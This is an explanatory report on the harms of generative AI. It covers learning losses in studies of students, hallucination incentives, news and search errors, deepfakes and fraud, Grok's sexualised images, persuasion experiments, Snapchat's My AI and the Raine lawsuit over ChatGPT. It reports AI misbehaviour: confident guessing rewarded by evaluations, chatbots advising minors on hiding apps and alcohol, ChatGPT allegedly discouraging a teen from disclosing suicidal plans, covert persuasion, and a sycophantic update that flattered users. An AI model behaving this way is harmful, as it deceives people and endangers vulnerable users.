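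Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, but hardly changed among fifth-graders. In college placement tests, students sped up only when they were unsupervised. The researchers couldn't see whether students had a chatbot open, but it is hard to explain this pattern any other way.

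The students also seem to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 80% right, they would now get 75%. The estimate comes from fewer than 7,000 answers, and the data fit a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%.

### Better homework, worse exams

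An experiment in Turkey gives stronger evidence that AI itself can reduce learning. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly divided nearly 1,000 high-school pupils into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and the third with only ordinary resources such as textbooks (Knowledge at Wharton).

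Pupils who used a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI but scored 17% lower on a later test without it, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils who used a chatbot that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but scored about the same on the test as pupils without AI.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county over 30 months. In June 2025 the pupils reported when they had first used AI. The researchers then compared how results changed among pupils who had started using AI and those who never had. The two groups had nearly identical results before the first group started using it.

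Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Pupils who had started at least two years before the national entrance exams scored 18% lower in the college exam and 24% lower in the high school exam. But most users had started more recently, and on average, users scored about 7% lower in the 2025 entrance exams.

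The losses also rose with use. Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' results are spread. If results follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle to below about 92% of the others. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. It is this large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores. Within a single subject, the effect is about half as large.

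The pupils also chose whether to use AI. The World Bank suggests that having parents move away for work might have led a child both to start using AI and to fall behind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had such a large drop in their results. Family troubles are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they could explain part of it. The study is most convincing on the direction of the effect, which agrees with the Turkish experiment and the ALEKS records.

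### Chatbots designed to teach

The best-known success is an AI physics tutor at Harvard. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that first-year students learned more in less time with it than in class, even though the classes used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* describes the chatbot as "content-rich" and "prompt engineered", meaning that its designers gave it course material and detailed instructions. Strömberg and colleagues point out that its users were also highly motivated, so the result may not carry over to younger, less motivated students.

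In Nigeria, an after-school programme supported by the World Bank used AI tutoring and raised results by 0.31 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil ahead of about 62% of the others. The after-school lessons also gave pupils more time to learn, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain.

A trial at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university was considering an AI tutor for all 40,000 of its students, and that the provost asked Jing Liu to test it first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the trial with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025, and describe it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add the tutor to their courses. The tutor drew on materials the instructors had selected.

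In sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. They also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't been to college. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests.

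The trial included only thirty instructors, and the estimate for all courses together, 0.29, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students without the tutor could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official chatbot, not of AI as a whole. Still, a university can't assume that a chatbot helps students just because it has the right course materials.

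Researchers have published 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, which combine the results of many studies, and all of them report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, examined 14 of them and found serious flaws (Barshay, 2026, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*). One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours of AI-assisted teaching a week with students who had no study sessions.

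By November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University had found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. These studies suggest that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce their work, but neither use helps consistently.

### Who does the thinking

Practice most likely explains these differences. A pupil who tries to solve an equation has to recall a method, apply it and notice mistakes, and this effort helps them remember the method later. A pupil who gets the solution from a chatbot finishes the homework without that practice, but one who gets only the next step still has to do the rest.

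The Chinese data fit this explanation. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, yet got high scores, which suggests that they were copying answers. AI users who spent as long on their homework as pupils without AI got similar exam results to them. These users may have been more conscientious to begin with, although their earlier results were no better.

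*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides similar evidence from 211 American undergraduates, some of whom were randomly allowed to use ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those students did better than the others on a test without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use AI, so this difference may have had other causes.

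*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 572 students that found no overall effect of AI on exam results. Motivation may help explain why the effects of AI look better in such experiments than in ordinary homework. Volunteers studying for a test have a reason to learn, while pupils doing homework may mainly want to finish it.

Withholding answers isn't always best. In one experiment that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. An answer may do little harm once a student has made a serious attempt. But two other experiments found no clear benefit from making students try first or from offering help before they asked, so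 the best timing is still uncertain.

The design of an AI tutor can also get pupils to practise more. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a five-month programming course for 770 high-school students in Taiwan. All of them had the same chatbot, but for some, an algorithm chose the order of the problems based on how they were doing. Those students' exam results were 0.15 standard deviations higher, apparently because they engaged more with the practice problems.

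*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, had 54 participants. According to Strömberg and colleagues, it found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had more trouble recalling their own arguments and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing. The study doesn't support claims that chatbots cause lasting damage to the brain, because the sample was small and a brain that is doing less work on a task may simply look less active.

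Teachers can also hand over too much of their work to AI. In spring 2025, researchers ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey, FutureEd reports. Teachers with access to an AI tool mostly used it to generate materials, which they hardly changed. Their pupils became less motivated, according to Walker and colleagues. Test scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, but not overall.

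### Would more time have helped?

The hint version in the Turkish experiment was a chatbot with extra instructions and input from teachers. OpenAI could probably have offered schools something similar, if less capable, before releasing ChatGPT to everyone. Pupils got the general product first, and Bastani and colleagues published their results in July 2024, almost 20 months after its release.

A teaching version alone would not have solved the problem, because a pupil who wants to finish quickly can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. General chatbots are attractive because they save effort, whereas a good tutor often makes pupils work harder. In a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, in Arizona schools, only half of 6,000 pupils used it to solve at least two problems a week, which Barshay still considers good for educational software.

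The Chinese county is a rough test of whether schools use extra time well. Few pupils there used AI in 2023. Use accelerated in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models, so most pupils started long after ChatGPT had made the risk obvious. The exam loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting, but the harm was still present after two years.

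Research also takes longer than releasing a new model. Maryland's tutor used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by the time the results came out in October 2026. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* advises schools not to rely only on studies of particular products, since a tool may have changed by the time the findings appear.

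## False information, fakes and fraud

A chatbot can give a wrong answer by mistake, and people can use AI to make fakes on purpose. AI can also change people's minds with true or false claims. Hasty releases explain only a small part of the harm. Models that anyone can download contribute more to fraud, and many of the other problems come from how developers train and restrict their products.

### Why chatbots state falsehoods

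Language models learn grammar from patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but many facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pre-training. The wrong dates will read as smoothly as the right ones. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

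A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests of AI discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on 4 of the rest. Guessing raises its score from 60 to 64. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its score to 28. The people who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

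Three of the birthday study's four authors work for OpenAI, which may find it convenient to blame the tests for guessing. But AI companies do compete on test scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results for tests of ability, while few publish them for shared tests of truthfulness and safety. Competition can therefore encourage guessing even when no company rushes a release.

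*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be right about everything. It also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right. Developers can use these estimates to make models answer "I don't know" more often.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, uses difficult factual questions to measure guessing by AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

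Astra's hallucination rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that answered far fewer questions correctly but usually declined to answer the rest would have a lower rate.

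Companies' own figures can't be compared with these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it published for an earlier Astra model from 4.2% to 2% on launch day in September. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its numbers gave the best estimate of the model's performance.

Google's results suggest that developers have a lot of control over how often their models guess. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash model had a guessing rate of 92% earlier in 2026. Artificial Analysis has since removed some easy questions, and Flash is a different type of model, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole fall to 4%. Models make things up because of how the technology works, but how often depends largely on their training.

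### Chatbots and the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW reports that the journalists didn't know which chatbot had written each answer.

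Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI chatbots' answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The figure for major inaccuracies is the best guide to how often the chatbots misinformed people, because an answer with a sourcing problem may still be true. However, some chatbots attributed false claims to real news organisations.

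Chatbots had improved since the BBC's first study in February 2025. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, apparently on similar questions. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly.

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, so they had a reason to judge them strictly, but that can't explain the differences between chatbots. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three had them in less than 25%. Since all four use similar technology, Google could probably have done much better. The EBU and BBC accused developers of not making the problem a priority.

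### Google's AI answers

Google launched AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, in the US in May 2024. Soon after, one of them suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that others recommended eating one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

Google said in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, that almost nobody had previously searched for how many rocks to eat, and that one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a software company had republished. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake, and that it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts.

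Haste does not explain these errors well. Google had let volunteers try AI answers in search for about a year, and it said it had also tested the summaries on a share of ordinary searches. It argued that nothing compares with having millions of people use a product, which is the usual argument for releasing early, but it already knew well that the web is full of jokes.

Google's AI search summaries have become more accurate. The start-up Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model (The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026)). Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble what people actually search for. The Decoder points out that the test also didn't show whether people would have found better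 answers in ordinary search results.

Google probably gives fewer wrong answers than the tens of millions an hour that Oumi calculated. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate across all of them would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But only 18% of searches produced a summary in March 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). At that rate there would be about 9 million wrong answers an hour, and fewer if ordinary questions are easier than the test questions.

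Checking the answers has become harder. Among the correct answers in Oumi's analysis, the share whose linked pages didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Few people follow the links. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because they appear more often for questions, which a short answer may settle.

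Other people can exploit this trust. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI presented this as fact. In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children, its worst rating, partly because children can't avoid them.

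### Fakes in the elections of 2024

Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had arranged the calls, and the US communications regulator fined him $6 million.

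Studies after the 2024 elections found much less damage than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases of AI use they examined, and argued that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

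Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss a lot, especially in private messages. But both findings indicate that AI added little to a large existing supply of political falsehoods, so withholding AI models would probably have made little difference to these elections.

### Cloned voices and fraud

Fraud is a more serious problem because a fake only has to deceive one person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of his colleagues. Stanford HAI describes criminals who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. One woman nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the supposed actor.

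Americans reported to the FBI that they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, including $2.95 billion lost to impostors. The two agencies' totals overlap, and neither shows how much of the money criminals obtained with AI rather than by older means, such as impersonating a bank in an ordinary phone call.

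Openly available models have probably contributed more to this harm than haste has. A criminal who runs a downloaded voice-cloning program doesn't have to get past a company's filters and has no account for a company to close. However, some fakes come from commercial services. Reporters traced the false Biden call to the voice company ElevenLabs, which suspended the user responsible.

ElevenLabs now offers a tool to detect its own audio. It also supports Content Credentials, a system for labelling AI-made material, as do Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Labels can help honest users, but criminals can choose software that doesn't add them. The developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023, so it is hard to tell how much fraud involves downloadable models.

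### Sexual images and the Grok case

People were using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent well before 2026, often with downloadable image models. In May 2025 the US made it a crime to publish such images and gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise photographs of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which would be about 160,000 a day. Grok was part of the social network X, so users could make and publish an image in the same place without having to find and install a separate program.

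Governments reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. The British government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which makes users easier to identify but doesn't protect the people in the pictures. It also said it had blocked the editing of real people into "revealing clothing".

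xAI's weak safeguards are the best explanation for this harm. The company ran Grok on its own computers and could restrict it once governments and the public objected, so it could have done so before the update. It had also had a warning. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler after an update that relaxed its safety filters, much as Microsoft's Tay had done nine years earlier. Competition may have encouraged xAI to be permissive, since this can attract users whom stricter chatbots refuse, but that is only a guess about its motives.

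### What the incident counts measure

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% rise is a poor measure of how much more harm AI caused.

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses victims no journalist writes about. Its editors check each submission, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. The monitor recently recorded an average of 326 incidents a month, almost as many as the database recorded in all of 2025.

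The database also combines reports of the same event into a single entry, so a scandal with thousands of victims can count the same as one car crash. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the increase came from closer media attention to AI.

The totals also don't account for how many people use AI. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between late 2024 and July 2025, so the number of recorded incidents per user may well have fallen. The counts are more useful for noticing new types of harm. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation generated by AI fell in 2025. But a language model sorted these reports into categories, and researchers haven't fully checked the results.

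### Persuasion in the open

AI can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

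The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, down from about 37.

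The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing when the other side made things up. A model that produces fluent guesses may therefore be as convincing as one that gives accurate information.

AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

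### Slow, covert influence

An AI company could also try to influence its users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 Americans who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

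The open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, detected a covert effect about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income only briefly, and in about 3.4% of conversations. The subject never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the rarity of these mentions can't fully explain the result, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

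Timing may explain some of the difference between the two methods. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much such effects can fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, though the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

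Users also noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

The experiment tested only one little-known issue and one hidden instruction, so a company that trained a model to be persuasive might have a larger effect. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. The danger comes mainly from the technology itself, because a chatbot's ability to produce many relevant claims quickly makes it both useful and persuasive. One company's restraint can't remove this danger. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, a model that anyone can download, also substantially changed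 people's views.

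## Emotional reliance on chatbots and harm to vulnerable users

Some of the people who confide in chatbots are children, and some are thinking about suicide. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers, and several of the families blame the race, alleging that OpenAI cut its safety tests to beat Google. There is good evidence that Snapchat's owner and OpenAI hurried important launches. But some of the worst faults were already known by then, and others came from deliberate choices about how a chatbot should behave.

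### My AI on Snapchat

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, built its chatbot, My AI, on OpenAI's technology. Snap first considered such a feature in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and launched it on 27 February, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. At first only subscribers to Snapchat+, a paid version of the app, could use My AI, but everyone else got it on 19 April.

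Snapchat first offered My AI to paying subscribers, many of whom were children. During those seven weeks, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17. A year later, that age group made up only about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK.

Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested My AI in March 2023, in a column that Eville Times (2023) reprinted. He told it that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on masking the smell of alcohol and cannabis. When he said his parents wanted to delete Snapchat, it encouraged him to talk to them honestly, then explained how to move the app to a device they didn't know about. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, posed as a 13-year-old girl going away with a man 18 years older. My AI told her to wait until she was ready for sex, but also suggested ways to make the occasion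 romantic.

Fowler found that the safeguards worked better in short conversations and that in longer ones My AI no longer seemed to take the user's age into account. Snap had warning of this kind of problem, because Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations ten days before My AI's launch.

Raskin, an outsider, guessed that competition had forced Snap to add AI before its rivals did. Some of Snap's staff also thought the launch was hasty. McKellar reports in *Redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* that senior engineering managers called it "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees warned that My AI could be "tricked into saying just about anything". Utah's lawyers chose these quotations for a lawsuit they filed in June 2025. Snap says it has added safety and privacy protections since the launch.

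These tests show what My AI would tell a child, but not how many children got such advice or followed it. In a later review, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, could still easily get similar answers using accounts posing as minors. A few more weeks of testing before launch might not have fixed the problem, given that Snap hadn't fixed it after months of real use.

### Britain's inquiry into the launch

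British law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. Snap's first assessment of My AI was dated 24 February, three days before the launch. The first four versions of the assessment all recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts using the data, and Snap had not done so. It had asked for a meeting in March, but this took place on 20 April, the day after My AI became available to everyone.

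In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, especially to children. It warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment the next month. The ICO accepted it and closed the case in May 2024 without ordering Snap to do anything. It also accepted a signed statement that Snap had mistakenly recorded a high risk to teenagers in all four earlier assessments.

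The regulator, the ICO, called the case a "warning shot for industry" in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). The warning was mild. Snap had a satisfactory assessment by 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, and My AI had been available the whole time. Boardman notes in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that the risks Snap listed included teenagers becoming lonely or isolated because they relied on the chatbot for emotional support. During the rollout, Snap removed a notice telling users that the technology was new and not to share sensitive information with it, but later restored the notice.

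This is strong evidence that Snap launched My AI before it had thought through the risks. But the inquiry was about personal data, so it didn't establish whether My AI had hurt anyone.

American authorities have made stronger accusations, which remain unproven. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI's "risks and harms" to young users (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). Snap replied that the agency "lacks concrete evidence", Reuters reported. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected to the referral and called the meeting that approved it "farcical". In November 2026 West Virginia sued Snap, alleging that it had released My AI to minors after only brief testing (Bot Mutiny, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot*, 2026).

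### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. That July, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish their tests in a week to meet the launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

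A member of the team that tested GPT-4o confirmed that the schedule was compressed but said the team had completed the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for safety staff but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

Testing also took place outside that week. More than 100 external testers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, but they continued until late June, six weeks after the launch, so some of their findings came too late to affect the launch.

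The hurried tests were for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. An extra month of testing might have made GPT-4o safer in those respects without examining how it would treat a depressed teenager over several months. OpenAI did recognise the danger of emotional reliance. In the system card it published that August, it described early testers using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and said the subject needed more study.

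### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, later began confiding in it, and by April was having more than 300 exchanges a day with it. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note.

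The Raines blame the race for this. They allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They say the earlier launch cut months of planned testing to seven days, according to PPC Land. They also say Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Tech Policy Press.

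The Raines also accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening ChatGPT's rules on self-harm, a subject it had originally refused to discuss. They allege that five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it instead to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take extra care with those topics.

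This second accusation is more relevant to Adam's death, and it would still apply if OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a year. The change wasn't obviously reckless, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person alone, and crisis counsellors are trained to listen. But it is dangerous to tell a chatbot to keep listening when it can't judge how serious the situation is or call anyone.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). PC Gamer reported that OpenAI also said the Raines had quoted selectively from his chats, and that it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" because,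 he said, OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The hundred referrals are a weaker defence for OpenAI than they seem. If they happened, they show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected that Adam might be in danger, yet the conversations continued. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Users had seen long conversations go wrong with Bing and My AI in early 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o came out, so OpenAI had time to work on the problem regardless of what happened in that one week of May 2024.

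About a month after the Raines sued, and almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts for parents when a teenager might be in distress. Some problems with ChatGPT's responses to teenagers were easy to find. In August 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). They chose their questions to look for faults, so the share in ordinary teenagers' conversations would be much lower.

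Seven more lawsuits followed the Raine case in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions (Fortune, 2025). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. One of those suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

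Several of these suits repeat the claim about the week of testing, but repetition doesn't make it better supported. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, relies on the same remark about the launch party that The Washington Post published two years earlier. Stronger evidence would be internal emails or sworn testimony about who wanted a delay and why.

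OpenAI says a California court has combined several of the mental-health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding. The Raines' claims about testing and the cause of Adam's death remain allegations.

### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began praising almost anything users told it. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. A model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest is usually called sycophancy. Adam Raine had died two weeks earlier, so this update can't have contributed to his death, though his parents allege that earlier versions were sycophantic too.

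*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with an update to ChatGPT. In post-training, OpenAI combines several scores to decide which answers to reward. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer is pleasant rather than good. Suppose the old scores give a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours the frank one. If users' clicks then add 2 points to the frank answer and 5 to the flattering one, training favours the flattering one, 11 to 10. OpenAI thought the new score from users' clicks had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought other changes, including to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, might have made the sycophancy worse.

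The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the good results. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

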